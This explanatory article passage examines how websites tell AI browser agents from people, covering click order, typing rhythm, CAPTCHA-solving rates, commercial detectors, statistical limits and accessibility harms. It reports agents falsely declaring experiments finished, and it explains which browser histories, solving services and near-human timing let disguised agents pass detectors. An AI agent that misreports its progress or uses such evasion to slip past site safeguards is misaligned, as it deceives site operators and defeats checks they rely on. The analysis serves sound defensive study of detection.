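However, the gap between 0.55 and 0.88 probably exaggerates the importance of process. The result classifier had one number, while the process classifier usually had several. Some of the process features are also just more detailed results. In a task where participants predict the next item in a sequence, for instance, the process features include accuracy at each of five levels of difficulty. An agent and a person with the same total score can differ on those features because they miss different items,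 as the students and chatbots did in chemistry.

An AUC of 0.88 is also too low to justify blocking visitors based on one task. If the scores of people and agents follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that flags 5% of people will catch only about half of the agents.

### The order of the clicks

One task was a familiar CAPTCHA in which participants select every image tile that shows a certain object. The researchers used two versions, one with a separate picture in each tile and one with a single picture divided into tiles. People and agents did about equally well (P = 0.77), but the order in which they clicked the tiles and how they moved between rows and columns reliably distinguished people from agents.

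Suppose the tiles of a three-by-three grid are numbered from left to right and top to bottom, and tiles 1, 2, 6 and 7 show a bicycle. One visitor clicks 1, 2, 6, 7, and another clicks 6, 2, 1, 7. Both solve the puzzle, but the first moves forward through the grid in all three steps, while the second moves forward in only one. Their finished selections are identical, but a program that records each click can tell them apart.

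One plausible reason for such a difference is that a model that receives the whole grid in a screenshot might list the matching tiles in reading order before its first click, whereas a person might start with the most obvious bicycle. But many people work through a grid row by row too, and four clicks give only three steps to judge. Click order is therefore more useful as one measurement among several than as a test on its own.

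### Limits of the comparison

All 97 people came from one recruitment platform, where many participants have practice with online experiments. People who are older, have poor eyesight or use a touchscreen might approach the tasks differently, and a detector trained on the 97 participants could mistake them for agents.

The agents saw screenshots rather than video. Many of the tasks on which they did worse than people involved moving images, such as judging which way a figure made of dots was walking. Rmus and colleagues expect these gaps to shrink as models get better at processing video. Seeing only screenshots should matter less for the 13 tasks on which the agents performed as well as people.

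The agents' instructions sometimes differed from those for people. In one task, participants turn over numbered tiles before deciding which of two rows has the higher average. People were told that they would lose points for each tile they turned over, but this was missing from the agents' prompt, so an agent that turned over more tiles than a person may have been following its instructions sensibly. In a visual memory task, the agents' prompt referred to both the original picture and the test screen as images they could see, while people had to remember the original. Some of the differences in process could therefore come from the set-up.

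Three of the four authors work for Proof of Human, a company that sells human verification and so benefits from evidence that process features work. The result would be more convincing if an independent group repeated the study with other participants and identical instructions. The three models date from 2025, and the same paper reports that fine-tuning on human data makes models harder to detect.

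### Newer models in ten experiments

*CogArena*, published by Fernandez and colleagues in October 2026, tested four newer, inexpensive models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 nano. Each model attempted each of ten experiments ten times through Browser Use, for 400 sessions in total. In 191 sessions, the agent declared the experiment finished before it was.

The researchers checked the remaining data for 39 patterns that people reliably show and divided these patterns into capacities and biases. A capacity is a pattern that an ideal solver would also show, such as being more accurate when the evidence is clearer. A bias is a departure from the ideal, or a preference that has no right answer. In sessions with enough data, the agents showed 31% of the capacities that could be tested and 66% of the biases.

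Preferences are therefore a poor way to screen out agents. Every testable session showed the usual human preference for saving more people in moral dilemmas. By contrast, no agent recognised previously seen pictures at a rate significantly above chance, and none stayed longer at a food source when the journey to the next one was long. Patterns linking response times to what happened in the task appeared in only 30 of 217 tests.

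These failures can't be used directly as a detector, because no people completed this version of the experiments. A pattern that is reliable across a hundred people may not be statistically significant in one person's short session, so many people might fail the same checks. Stronger models may also do better. GPT-5.6 Sol, which completed each experiment once, had a higher average score for human patterns than the four cheaper models. On the combined score, which also covered completion and accuracy, it beat the best of them on only four of the ten tasks.

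One human-like pattern doesn't prove that a participant is a person either. *An AI agent can complete the Attention Network Test* describes an agent built for one attention experiment. Conflicting information slowed the agent's responses by an amount within the range seen in 796 people. But its response times were unusual in other ways. Their distribution had two separate peaks, and the link between one trial and the next was too strong.

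### Too consistent, or just different?

A classifier trained on process features can respond to any difference between agents and people, including differences unrelated to consistency. Suppose people turn over four tiles on average before choosing, agents turn over eight, and both groups have a standard deviation of one tile. If the counts roughly follow bell curves, the number of tiles separates the groups almost perfectly, even though the agents vary exactly as much as people do. To show that agents are more consistent than people, a study would have to compare the spread within each group as well as the averages.

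Much of the evidence on single agents suggests that they differ from humans in their method rather than in varying too little. The chatbots' answers fit the students' order of difficulty less closely than the students' own answers did. In *CogArena*, the agents' response times had a median coefficient of variation between 0.27 and 0.58, depending on the task. For 28 of the 40 combinations of model and task, the model scored zero for human patterns in some sessions but not in others. The same agent would therefore often behave differently from one visit to a website to the next.

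Shared mistakes are better evidence of excess consistency, but the consistency they show is between accounts rather than within a single account. A model can use an unfamiliar method and vary from run to run, but a hundred accounts running on it will still give the same wrong answers more often than a hundred unrelated people would.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested the two explanations more directly by measuring how well open models predicted the responses of about 208,000 people in hundreds of psychology experiments. Models trained to be assistants predicted them slightly worse than the base models they came from. The assistants' most likely answers also matched people's responses less often than the base models' did. Assistant training may make a model's answers less varied, but that alone would not lower the match,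 so the training also changed which answers the models favoured. Adding randomness would not by itself bring those answers back in line with people's.

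## CAPTCHAs and commercial bot detectors

Most people have encountered this kind of test as a CAPTCHA, short for Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart. For years, visitors had to give the right answer to pass. The most common system today scores each visitor in the background and requires no answer.

### From puzzles to background scores

According to *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026), CAPTCHAs were originally meant to make it unprofitable to open thousands of accounts by machine. They require a task that takes a person a few seconds but is expensive to automate.

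Early CAPTCHAs required visitors to type distorted letters, which software of the time was bad at reading. When the software improved, websites switched to image grids ("select every square with a traffic light") and simple puzzles, such as sliding a missing piece into place. *Perceptual Gaps* (2026) notes that current chatbots have little trouble with distorted text or images.

The "I'm not a robot" tick box, part of Google's reCAPTCHA v2, was a step towards background scoring. Any script can tick a box, so the tick itself proves very little. The result depends on what Google's software has observed about the browser and the visitor up to that point. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the image grid appears only if those observations are inconclusive. An invisible version of reCAPTCHA v2 has no box and shows a grid only to visitors who seem risky.

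reCAPTCHA v3 has no puzzle at all. It gives each session a score from 0.0 to 1.0, where a higher score means that the visitor is more likely to be human. The default cut-off is 0.5. Cloudflare's Turnstile also works mostly in the background, by checking the browser, while hCaptcha still relies heavily on image puzzles.

Ousat and colleagues looked for these four systems on the landing pages of 350,174 popular websites and found at least one on 35,786.

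| System | What a visitor usually sees | Sites using it |
|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA v3 | Nothing | 24,073 |
| reCAPTCHA v2 | A tick box or nothing, sometimes followed by an image grid | 8,908 |
| Turnstile | A tick box or nothing | 1,642 |
| hCaptcha | An image puzzle | 1,164 |

Many sites use CAPTCHAs only on login or checkout pages, so the true numbers are higher. The count may overstate the share of reCAPTCHA v3, since a site can run its invisible check on a landing page without annoying visitors.

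### How well people and machines solve the puzzles

People had lost their advantage over bots on many CAPTCHAs before AI agents became common. 爱范儿's *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码，最聪明的AI，遇上最笨的人类* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, cites a 2023 study that compared people's results with those of bots in published attacks. On the puzzle types with data for both, people were right 50% to 85% of the time and bots 85% to 100%.

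Most of those bots were built for one kind of puzzle. General-purpose models did worse in *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which tested seven models on 378 puzzles of 18 types. Given the instructions a person would see, the models solved an average of 42.3% on the first try. GPT-5 did best, with 59.4%. Earlier studies found that services employing people to solve CAPTCHAs got 80% to 90% right on the first try.

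The models' success rates varied widely between puzzle types. They did well when they only had to recognise something, such as a particular animal, but solved fewer than 20% of the puzzles in six of the 18 types. Those six included counting the dots on dice, clicking icons in order and placing a dot at the end of a path. GPT-5 often described the right method and then gave the wrong position or total. In one dice puzzle, it added its counts correctly but got 92 instead of 69 because it had misread the dice.

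A low success rate is less of an obstacle if a website allows several tries. At 60% per try, a model has a 94% chance of solving at least one of three puzzles, if the tries are independent. At 10%, the chance is 27%. When the researchers redesigned the animal puzzle to require precise clicking and counting, the success rate of leading models fell from over 95% to 0%. But a puzzle has to remain easy for people with poor eyesight or little patience, which limits how difficult designers can make it.

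The models in that study date from 2025, and the evidence on newer ones is mixed. In September 2026, GPT-6 completed all 48 levels of a web game that parodies CAPTCHAs, with tasks such as parking a car and drawing a perfect circle. That same month, *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) relayed an account of a powerful Claude model that Anthropic had not released widely. The model had to find the shape that didn't match the others, but it kept reconsidering its choice until the puzzle expired. Neither result is a measured success rate, but they suggest that a model's general ability is a poor predictor of its performance on a particular puzzle.

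An operator without a capable model can pay a commercial service to solve CAPTCHAs, for between 10 cents and $5 per thousand. Ousat and colleagues tested seven of these services. Each passed reCAPTCHA v2 in all 100 trials, and the six that offered Turnstile also passed it every time. With reCAPTCHA v3, the average success rate was only 23%, and the best service reached 63%. A service can solve a puzzle for a visitor, but v3 scores the session in which the visitor obtained the pass.

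hCaptcha's developers still defend puzzles. hCaptcha (2026) argues that the puzzles slow attackers down and raise their costs, even as AI gets better at solving them. That is a reasonable case for puzzles as a toll, but a solved puzzle is no longer good evidence that the visitor is a person.

### What a detector takes in and returns

A commercial detector can assess a visitor before the page has loaded, because the network address and headers of the first request may link the visitor to a data centre or to recent abuse. Large providers have an advantage because they see the same addresses on many sites. Cloudflare, for example, analyses more than a trillion requests a day.

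Once the page loads, a script can read browser properties such as language, time zone, window size and graphics hardware. Contradictions between these can reveal a disguised browser. Cookies can show whether the browser has a history or is new. The script may also record behaviour, including pointer movement, click timing, scrolling and typing rhythm. Resemble AI, which sells detection software, uses all of these behavioural signals in its agent detector and treats the browser details as supporting context (Rijo, 2026, *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents*).

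The detector combines this evidence into a score, and the website decides how to use the score. A shop using reCAPTCHA v3 might let visitors above 0.7 pay at once, ask those between 0.3 and 0.7 for a code sent by email, and turn away the rest. A news site might use the scores only to count its readers. "The detector caught the agent" can therefore mean that the agent got a low score, faced an extra check, or was blocked.

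Detectors that collect behavioural data don't always give it much weight. Agrawal reports in *Guilty until proven human* that Operator, an early OpenAI agent, pasted its text and moved the pointer in straight lines, yet reCAPTCHA v3 rated it as human with high confidence. He concludes that such detectors measure the browser, the network address and the cookies rather than behaviour. Agrawal co-founded Roundtable, which sells a competing detector based on behaviour.

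In a university study, Ousat and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by running four agents on their own test sites and changing only the browser each agent used. In unfamiliar browsers, reCAPTCHA v3 scored every agent 0.1. In a browser with a long history of ordinary use and an established account, the same agents scored between 0.7 and 1.0. The agents typed and clicked as before, so behaviour can't explain the change. However, the experiment relied on only one such browser profile, and Google's scoring may differ on other sites.

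Turnstile, by contrast, accepted two of the agents once they used a genuine copy of Chrome, regardless of its history, and accepted a third in every browser. It always refused the fourth, which could click without moving the pointer. Turnstile may therefore check how a click is produced, but one agent is weak evidence for this.

### Precursor and the whole session

A check at login covers only a few seconds of a visit. On July 13, 2026, Cloudflare began rolling out Precursor, which follows a visitor's behaviour for the whole session. Elmore and Wolters argue in *Introducing Precursor* that modern bots can look legitimate in short bursts but have difficulty sustaining human-like behaviour over time.

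Cloudflare adds a small script to each page that passes through its network. The script records pointer movement, the timing of key presses, which part of the page is active and whether the page is visible. At regular intervals it sends these records, but not which keys were pressed, to Cloudflare's servers, where small programs compare different kinds of record. One checks that keyboard events occur only when a text field is selected, and another compares pointer activity with the time the page was visible. A program that triggers events directly may produce events that are each realistic but could not occur together.

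The evidence accumulates during the session, so a bot can't clear it by reloading the page. Elmore and Wolters give the example of an automated pointer that moves in straight lines, always at the same speed, and keeps returning to the same starting point. A person could make one such movement but is unlikely to make dozens.

A longer record could help a detector by letting it combine many weak signals. Suppose a certain kind of pointer movement is 1.3 times as common among agents as among people. One such movement is almost worthless as evidence, but thirty independent ones would multiply the odds that the visitor is an agent by 1.3³⁰, or about 2,600. In practice the gain is smaller, because movements by the same visitor aren't independent. Someone who moves the mouse in unusually straight lines, perhaps because of a disability or an uncommon device, will probably do so throughout the session.

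Precursor can feed into Cloudflare's bot score, which runs from 1 to 99, with low scores for likely bots. According to Cloudflare, website owners can choose between Monitor mode, in which Precursor's findings don't affect the score, and Armed mode, in which they do. Some sites may see more visitors with scores below 30 in Armed mode. Cloudflare can also require another challenge from a visitor who has already passed one, according to its *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026).

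The Precursor announcement gives neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate. In the FP-Agent comparison, Wang and colleagues found that Cloudflare's free controls stopped only one of seven agents, but that comparison came out two months before Precursor, so it doesn't show how well Precursor works. Precursor should help most with long visits, since a very short visit gives it little more data than a single check would.

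### Tests by companies that sell detectors

Much of the published evidence on commercial detectors comes from their competitors. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compares the company's own detector, Proof of Human, with four others. Traditional bots, browser automation tools and AI agents each attempted five tasks, such as signing up for an account and writing a review. Each of the three attempted every task ten times per detector, so each detector was tested on 150 automated sessions.

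The detection rates ranged from 33% to 87%. Roundtable's own product had the highest rate, followed by reCAPTCHA v3 and hCaptcha, and FingerprintJS Pro and Turnstile had the lowest. Roundtable attributes the top three products' higher rates to their use of behavioural as well as device data, but the products differ in many other ways, so the experiment can't show that this was the cause. The rates also combine three kinds of bot, so a detector could do well overall and still miss many AI agents. hCaptcha's rate is an upper limit because Roundtable counted a session as caught if hCaptcha showed a puzzle that the agent didn't solve, and many agents refused to try.

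With 150 sessions per detector, chance alone could shift each rate by up to about eight percentage points. The gap between first and last place is far larger, but smaller differences may be due to chance. Roundtable also acknowledges that the benchmark did not measure how often each product flagged people, so a product that challenged every visitor would have come first.

Resemble AI's figures are more dramatic and harder to assess. On October 29, 2026, the company released a detector called RAD-S1. By its own account, RAD-S1 caught 98.8% or more of the agents that tried to conceal that they were automated, compared with 3.1% to 14.8% for six popular tools. Resemble AI named the six tools and broke the results down by evasion technique. But as Rijo pointed out in November, it did not publish the number of sessions, a list of the agents or the rate at which RAD-S1 wrongly flags people as agents.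 Without these, the figures show little more than that RAD-S1 did much better than the other tools on a test that Resemble AI designed.

Roundtable's *Invisible, continuous verification* reports a 98.8% detection rate for agents for the company's own product, the same rate Resemble AI claimed, and a false alarm rate of 0.2%. The false alarm rate makes this claim more useful than Resemble AI's, although the page doesn't describe the people or agents tested. In Roundtable's own earlier benchmark, the product caught 87% of bots. A detection rate depends on the visitors tested as well as the detector, so the product may have improved since then, or the newer set may have been easier.

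### Near-perfect in the laboratory, poor in the field

Results from live websites are far below 98.8%. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports a test in which DataDome, another seller of bot protection, sent ten automated visitors to each of 21,491 sites. All ten got through on 65.3% of the sites. AIMultiple, which compares business software, measured a block rate of 16.0% across 92 domains that used DataDome.

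These numbers don't contradict the laboratory scores, partly because a live site has to keep false alarms extremely low. DataDome puts its own false alarm rate at under 0.01%, or fewer than one person seeing a challenge "per 10,000 served". (The wording leaves it unclear whether the 10,000 are people or challenges, and only the former would give a false alarm rate in the usual sense.)

Suppose the scores of people and agents follow bell curves of equal width and the detector has an AUC of 0.98, which would be an excellent result in a paper. The table shows how many agents the detector would catch at different cut-offs.

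| People wrongly flagged | Agents caught |
|---|---|
| 5% | 90% |
| 1% | 72% |
| 0.1% | 43% |
| 0.01% | 21% |

The detector is the same in every row. The last row is only a rough guide, because real scores rarely follow perfect bell curves and the tails matter a great deal at 0.01%. But a block rate of 16% doesn't mean a detector is bad at ranking visitors. Its owner may have decided that losing a customer is worse than admitting a bot.

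Laboratory detectors also usually train on the agents they are later tested on. The FP-Agent classifier did much worse on a task it hadn't trained on when it used only behavioural data. A commercial detector must handle millions of different pages, new agents and updates to old ones, and some visitors actively try to evade it.

A website's settings also affect whether a bot gets through. A site may have no detector, run one only at checkout, or set it to observe without blocking. Some sites let certain bots in on purpose. In a test like DataDome's, any of these can look like a failure to detect the bot. Laboratory studies instead count a correct label as a success, even if no website would have acted on it.

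Finally, field measurements are hard to check because nobody knows for certain which visitors are agents. In an experiment, the researchers start every agent themselves, but a live site's statistics count any agent that passes as a person as human. Fortune (2026) makes this point about estimates of automated traffic, which include only bots that identify themselves or match a known signature. A company can therefore report that its detector performs well on its customers' sites without knowing how many agents it missed.

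### Agents that identify themselves

Some agents don't hide, and some websites don't want to keep them out. Cloudflare (2026) argues that whether a visitor is human is often the wrong question, because there are "wanted bots" and "unwanted humans". A shop may welcome an agent that buys shoes for a customer but not a person who is testing stolen cards. The shop would find it more useful to know who is responsible for the visitor than whether the visitor is human.

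An agent can state its name in its requests, but anyone can copy that name, so a site that admits visitors by name can also admit attackers. Pogorelec reports that an attacker testing stolen passwords on one online marketplace disguised 414,210 visits as traffic from an AI agent.

A cryptographic signature prevents others from impersonating a company's agent. The company creates two linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. The agent's software uses the secret key to sign each request, and the website uses the public key to check the signature. Someone without the secret key can't produce a valid signature, and a signature that covers the time and the destination can't be reused later or on another site. The website can apply its own rules to each company's agents, such as letting them read prices but not create accounts. Because the check doesn't measure typing or pointer movement,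 a person's odd habits can't cause a false alarm.

Cloudflare is also developing a broader protocol, called PACT, with Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Shopify, and the group plans to submit it for standardisation, according to TechSpot's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Edge, and Firefox to tackle bot traffic* (2026). *Keeping the internet authentic* (Collins, 2026) says PACT is meant to verify legitimate visits by both people and AI agents. It was not yet in use at the end of July 2026. In *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet*, Manic (2026) advises websites to start treating "is this a person" and "is this agent allowed" as separate questions.

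People's browsers don't sign their requests in this way, so a missing signature is no evidence of a machine. An operator who wants an agent to pass as human will leave the signature out, and the website then has to judge the browser and the behaviour. Signing can still make that job easier, because the detector no longer has to judge the honest agents.

A website could go further and require every visitor to prove they are human. But an agent working in its owner's browser might present the owner's proof, much as the agents in Ousat and colleagues' experiment benefited from a browser with a good history. The researchers recommend tying such trust to a particular phone or computer so that an attacker can't copy it to a thousand machines. That would make large fleets of agents more expensive, but it wouldn't reveal whether the owner or an agent was using the device.

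## From a signal to a verdict

Whether a detector's score justifies blocking a visitor depends on how much agents differ from people, how much data a session contains and how common agents are among visitors.

### The limit on any detector

Total variation distance (TV) measures how different two sources of data are. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines it as the largest difference between any event's probability under one source and its probability under the other. For web sessions, an event could be "the visitor pasted some text" or any combination of things the page can record. If 30% of agents and 20% of people paste text, and no other event differs by more than 10 percentage points between the two groups, the TV is 0.1. TV ranges from 0 for identical sources to 1 for sources that never produce the same data.

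Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that every possible detector obeys

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

Flagging a session is an event, so the share of agents that a detector catches can exceed its false alarm rate by at most the TV. The AUC is the area under the curve that plots the share of agents caught against the false alarm rate. The highest curve allowed by this limit starts at a height equal to the TV, rises in a straight line to 1 and stays there. The area under that curve is the right-hand side of the formula, so the AUC can't exceed it.

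A TV of 0.1 therefore allows an AUC of at most 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, which is not much better than guessing. An AUC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55. Catching 90% of agents while flagging only 1% of people requires an even higher TV, at least 0.89. With a TV of 0.1 and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a detector can catch at most 10.1% of agents.

Sadasivan and colleagues wrote about text, but the bound holds for any two sources, including typing and pointer movement. They also argued that detection will get harder as models learn to write more like people. To support this, they estimated the TV between ordinary web text and the output of four sizes of GPT-2, and found that it shrank as the model grew. This is weak evidence of a general trend, because to make the estimate feasible they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared only the order of the groups, which discards most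 of what distinguishes one text from another. GPT-2 also had none of the assistant training that, according to Binz and colleagues, makes newer models match people less well.

### The reply: collect more samples

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but argue that it is too pessimistic in practice, because a detector can often judge many samples at once, such as a social media account's history of posts. If the samples are independent and the TV for a single sample is above 0, however small, the TV between n human samples and n machine samples approaches 1 as n grows.

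In their formula, the number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², so halving the TV means collecting about four times as many. Fewer are enough if the machine sometimes does things that people never do. If one agent action in ten is physically impossible for a person and the other nine are indistinguishable from a person's, the TV for a single action is only 0.1. Even so, 44 independent actions would be enough to detect 99% of agents with no false alarms.

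The two papers' results are compatible, because the bound applies to whatever the detector judges at one time, and the total variation distance (TV) between humans and agents is larger for a session of 500 keystrokes than for one keystroke. The papers differ on how much data a detector will usually have.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs, with machine-written versions from models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Existing detectors improved from an AUC of around 0.5 on short passages to around 0.9 on long ones. In another experiment, a simple classifier's AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it judged two passages from the same source instead of a single passage. That jump is suspiciously large, because a second independent passage should raise an AUC of 0.73 only to about 0.81 if the scores follow bell curves of equal width. Something else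 may have helped the classifier, such as the same passages appearing in both training and test pairs.

Independence is the condition that real sessions are least likely to meet. Ten posts about one football match share much of their vocabulary, so the tenth adds less information than the first. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their formula to groups of related samples, such as sentences on one topic. The number of samples needed then rises with the size of the groups and with how strongly each sample depends on earlier ones.

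### How many keystrokes are enough?

Consider a program that types almost like a person. Its inter-key times, measured from press to press, have logarithms that follow a bell curve with the same mean as the human ones, but the standard deviation is only 90% as large. (Logarithms suit typing because they turn a lopsided distribution with a long tail into something closer to a bell curve.)

A detector can compare how probable each inter-key time would be for the program and for a person. The natural logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is the evidence that the keystroke provides, in units called nats. When the program is typing, the average evidence per keystroke is

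D = ln(1/r) + r²/2 − 1/2

where r is the program's standard deviation divided by the person's. With r = 0.9, this gives 0.1054 + 0.405 − 0.5, or about 0.0104 nats. A typical keystroke therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the program by only about 1.01.

Over a long sample, the false alarm rate of the best test falls roughly as e^(−nD), where n is the number of inter-key times and the test keeps catching a fixed share of programs. For a rate of one in a thousand,

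n ≈ ln(1000) / D ≈ 6.91 / 0.01036 ≈ 670

That is about 134 words of English, or nearly two and a half minutes of steady typing at the speed of the students Wang and colleagues recorded. A login form might provide 30 keystrokes, and the best test would then catch fewer than 1% of these programs at the same false alarm rate.

The figure of 670 is an approximation for long samples, and it doesn't specify how many programs the test would miss. A more exact calculation for this example shows that 670 inter-key times would catch about three quarters of the programs. Catching 99% would take about 1,340.

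A larger difference in spread can be detected with far less data. If the program's standard deviation were half the person's, D would be 0.318 nats and about 22 inter-key times would be enough. The agents in Wang and colleagues' study were even easier to detect because of their speed. Long samples matter mainly for programs that type at a human pace.

Real typing would require more than 670 inter-key times, for two reasons. One is that neighbouring times are related. Someone who hesitates over a difficult sentence types several slow letters in a row, so the second slow letter gives a detector less information than the first. If the logarithm of each time had a correlation of 0.5 with the one before it, and the correlation faded steadily with distance, a test that measured only the spread would need about 1,100 inter-key times.

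Differences between people are a more serious obstacle. The calculation assumed that everyone's typing varies by the same amount. Suppose each person has their own standard deviation, and that these follow a bell curve whose width is 10% of the average. About 16% of people would then type at least as steadily as the program. Collecting more keystrokes would measure their steadiness more precisely, but they would still look like the program. A detector would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as where the pauses fall or a record of how each person usually types.

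### When agents are rare

Suppose a website receives a million sessions, 2% of them from agents, and uses a detector that catches 99% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people. It flags 19,800 of the 20,000 agent sessions and 9,800 of the 980,000 human ones. About a third of the flagged sessions therefore come from people, even though the detector classifies 99% of each group correctly.

The balance depends on how common agents are. The table shows the same detector on three websites with a million sessions each.

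| Share of sessions by agents | Agents flagged | People flagged | People among all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1,980 | 9,980 | 83% |
| 2% | 19,800 | 9,800 | 33% |
| 20% | 198,000 | 8,000 | 4% |

Few website owners know which row applies to them. Wang and colleagues cite Cloudflare's estimate that AI bots made 8.7% of web page requests in 2025, but this includes crawlers, which don't click or type. The share of agents also differs between parts of a site. A page that sells concert tickets probably attracts a larger share of agents than a help page, so the same score is more likely to come from an agent there.

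A lower false alarm rate would help, but it is hard to verify. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would require testing the detector on about 3,000 human sessions, ideally from 3,000 different people, with no false alarms.

A second test clears fewer wrongly flagged people when its mistakes are related to those of the first. If every flagged visitor in the example took another test with the same error rates, and the two tests made unrelated mistakes, only 98 people would fail both, along with 19,602 agents. In practice the mistakes are often related. Someone who fails the first test because they never touch a mouse will fail any other test that looks for pointer movement.

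### People who look like machines

A single false alarm rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose that 1% of human visitors navigate with a keyboard alone, and that a detector flags half of them but only 0.5% of everyone else. Its overall false alarm rate is about 1%, the same as that of a detector that flags 1% of every group.

Keyboard users are a realistic example. Many people who are blind or can't control a mouse move through a page with the Tab key, often with a screen reader, which reads the page aloud. In *WebsiteBot Plug-in and Flagging Users with Accessibility Challenges*, a post on an Adobe user forum, catherine_kumseun (2021) described a plug-in for Adobe's visitor statistics that treated desktop visitors as likely bots if they never moved the mouse. She asked whether it would mislabel people who use only a keyboard. It would, although the post doesn't give any figures.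 The mistake would distort visitor counts, and it would lock people out if a website used the same rule to block visitors.

*Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021), a draft by the web standards organisation W3C, describes more serious consequences. People who reached Google's "I'm not a robot" box with a keyboard often got a visual puzzle instead of a pass. Some who then asked for the audio version were told that their computer might be sending automated queries, and could go no further. W3C's own tests on Google's demonstration page mostly went well, so not every keyboard user was affected. Private browsing and blocked cookies seemed to make the problem more likely.

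W3C welcomes background scoring in principle, because visitors who pass have no puzzle to solve. But when a score is unclear, many websites may fall back on a puzzle. A false alarm then delays a sighted person and may shut a blind person out altogether. Smashing Magazine's *The Accessibility Problem With Authentication Methods Like CAPTCHA* (2025) describes a survey from 2023 to 2024 in which screen reader users ranked CAPTCHAs as the most problematic feature of the web, ahead of missing image descriptions and poor keyboard access.

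Dictation, password managers and browser autofill can make a person's text appear all at once, as Claude's does. There is less evidence about people who use these tools. Wang and colleagues didn't report results for them, so their study can't show how often a detector would mistake them for agents.

Some detectors would make this mistake. *A Hybrid CAPTCHA Combining Generative AI with Keystroke Dynamics* (2025) describes a test in which visitors type a short answer. The system labels a visitor a bot if they paste the answer, if the standard deviation of the delays between keystrokes is 20 milliseconds or less, or if they finish an answer of more than three characters within 150 milliseconds. A login page with the same rules would reject everyone who pastes a password from a password manager.

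The 20-millisecond rule could also flag very practised typists. A five-letter answer has only four delays between keystrokes, so their measured spread can vary a lot by chance. If the delays follow a bell curve, a typist whose usual standard deviation is 79 milliseconds, the average for Wang and colleagues' students, would fall below the limit about 2% of the time. For a steadier typist with a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds, the figure would be about 14%. The system's developers tested it on 15 volunteers who solved three puzzles each, too few to reveal such differences.

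Practice can make people look automated in other ways. Someone who knows a website well goes straight to the right link, much like the visitors whom Akamai's classifier mistook for agents.

Other false alarms have nothing to do with behaviour. According to Castle's *How bot detection misfires on non-mainstream browsers and privacy tools*, people who use ad blockers, VPNs or privacy-oriented browsers such as Brave are more likely to look suspicious to a detector. Castle sells bot detection, so it has little reason to exaggerate the problem. Behavioural evidence could help these visitors, since an unusual browser matters less if the visitor types and scrolls normally. The same evidence could count against a keyboard user with an ordinary browser. Detectors that penalise non-native writers make a similar error, because those writers' normal behaviour happens to resemble a machine's.

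### Sessions shared by a person and an agent

Many agents now run in their owner's browser, so a person and an agent can easily share a session. The discussion so far has assumed that each session belongs to only one of them. The person might log in, choose a flight and then ask the agent to fill in the passenger details. Or the agent might do most of the work and hand over to the person for a password or a payment.

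Statistics for a whole session can hide such a handover. Suppose a person types 400 characters with an average gap of 120 milliseconds, and an agent then types 100 characters with gaps of 5 milliseconds. The average for the session falls only to 97 milliseconds, which is still a normal human speed. The median gap is still one of the person's, because the person produced four fifths of the gaps.

A detector could score each minute separately, but every extra score is another chance of a false alarm. If each minute has a false alarm rate of 1% and the errors are independent, a person who stays for ten minutes has a 9.6% chance of being flagged at least once. Keeping the rate for the whole visit at 1% would require a rate of about 0.1% per minute. That is feasible when the gaps between keystrokes are 5 milliseconds, but one minute doesn't contain enough keystrokes to detect a program that types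 almost like a person.

Looking for a sudden change in a visitor's behaviour may work better, because the detector can compare the visitor with their own earlier behaviour, so it matters less that some people are naturally steadier than others. But a person's behaviour also changes suddenly when they switch from typing to dictation or let the browser fill in an address.

Precursor can challenge a visitor again after they have passed a test, which would suit sessions that a person hands over to an agent. But because it accumulates evidence throughout the session, a long stretch of human behaviour before the handover could count in the agent's favour. The outcome depends on how much weight Precursor gives recent actions, which Cloudflare doesn't explain in its announcement.

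The studies of AI agents also trained their detectors on sessions that each had one label. Choudhary and colleagues added a third label, "agent", which lets a website treat agents differently from simple bots, but it applies to the whole session. A session shared by a person and an agent has no single correct label. A shop might need to know only who confirmed the payment, while a survey researcher needs to know who answered each question.

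Signed requests could separate an agent's actions from a person's in a shared session if agents signed only what they did themselves. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent that supports Web Bot Auth, a method for signing requests, can choose when to sign. But they list four of the five agents in their study that ran on the user's own computer as not taking part (Atlas Agent, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern), and local agents are the most likely to share a session with a person.

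### Is typing rhythm biometric data?

A detector that follows visitors for a whole session collects a detailed record of how they move and type. The password experiment by Killourhy and Maxion showed that such a record can help identify a person as well as distinguish them from a machine.

The main law in the EU is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 4(14) defines biometric data as data from the technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics that "allow or confirm" that person's unique identification. In *Balancing Security and Privacy*, Martínez Llamas, Vranckaert and colleagues (2025) conclude that mouse and keystroke patterns fall under this definition.

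That doesn't make it illegal to use them against bots. Article 9 prohibits processing biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" a person, with a few exceptions such as explicit consent. Martínez Llamas and colleagues argue that a detector which only sorts people from bots, without identifying anyone, falls outside this ban. The website still needs a legal basis, most likely its legitimate interest in security. To rely on that, it has to show that the processing is necessary and weigh its own interest against the effect on visitors. It also can't reuse the data for unrelated purposes such as advertising. If the detector stores a cookie or other file on the visitor's device, a separate EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, may require consent.

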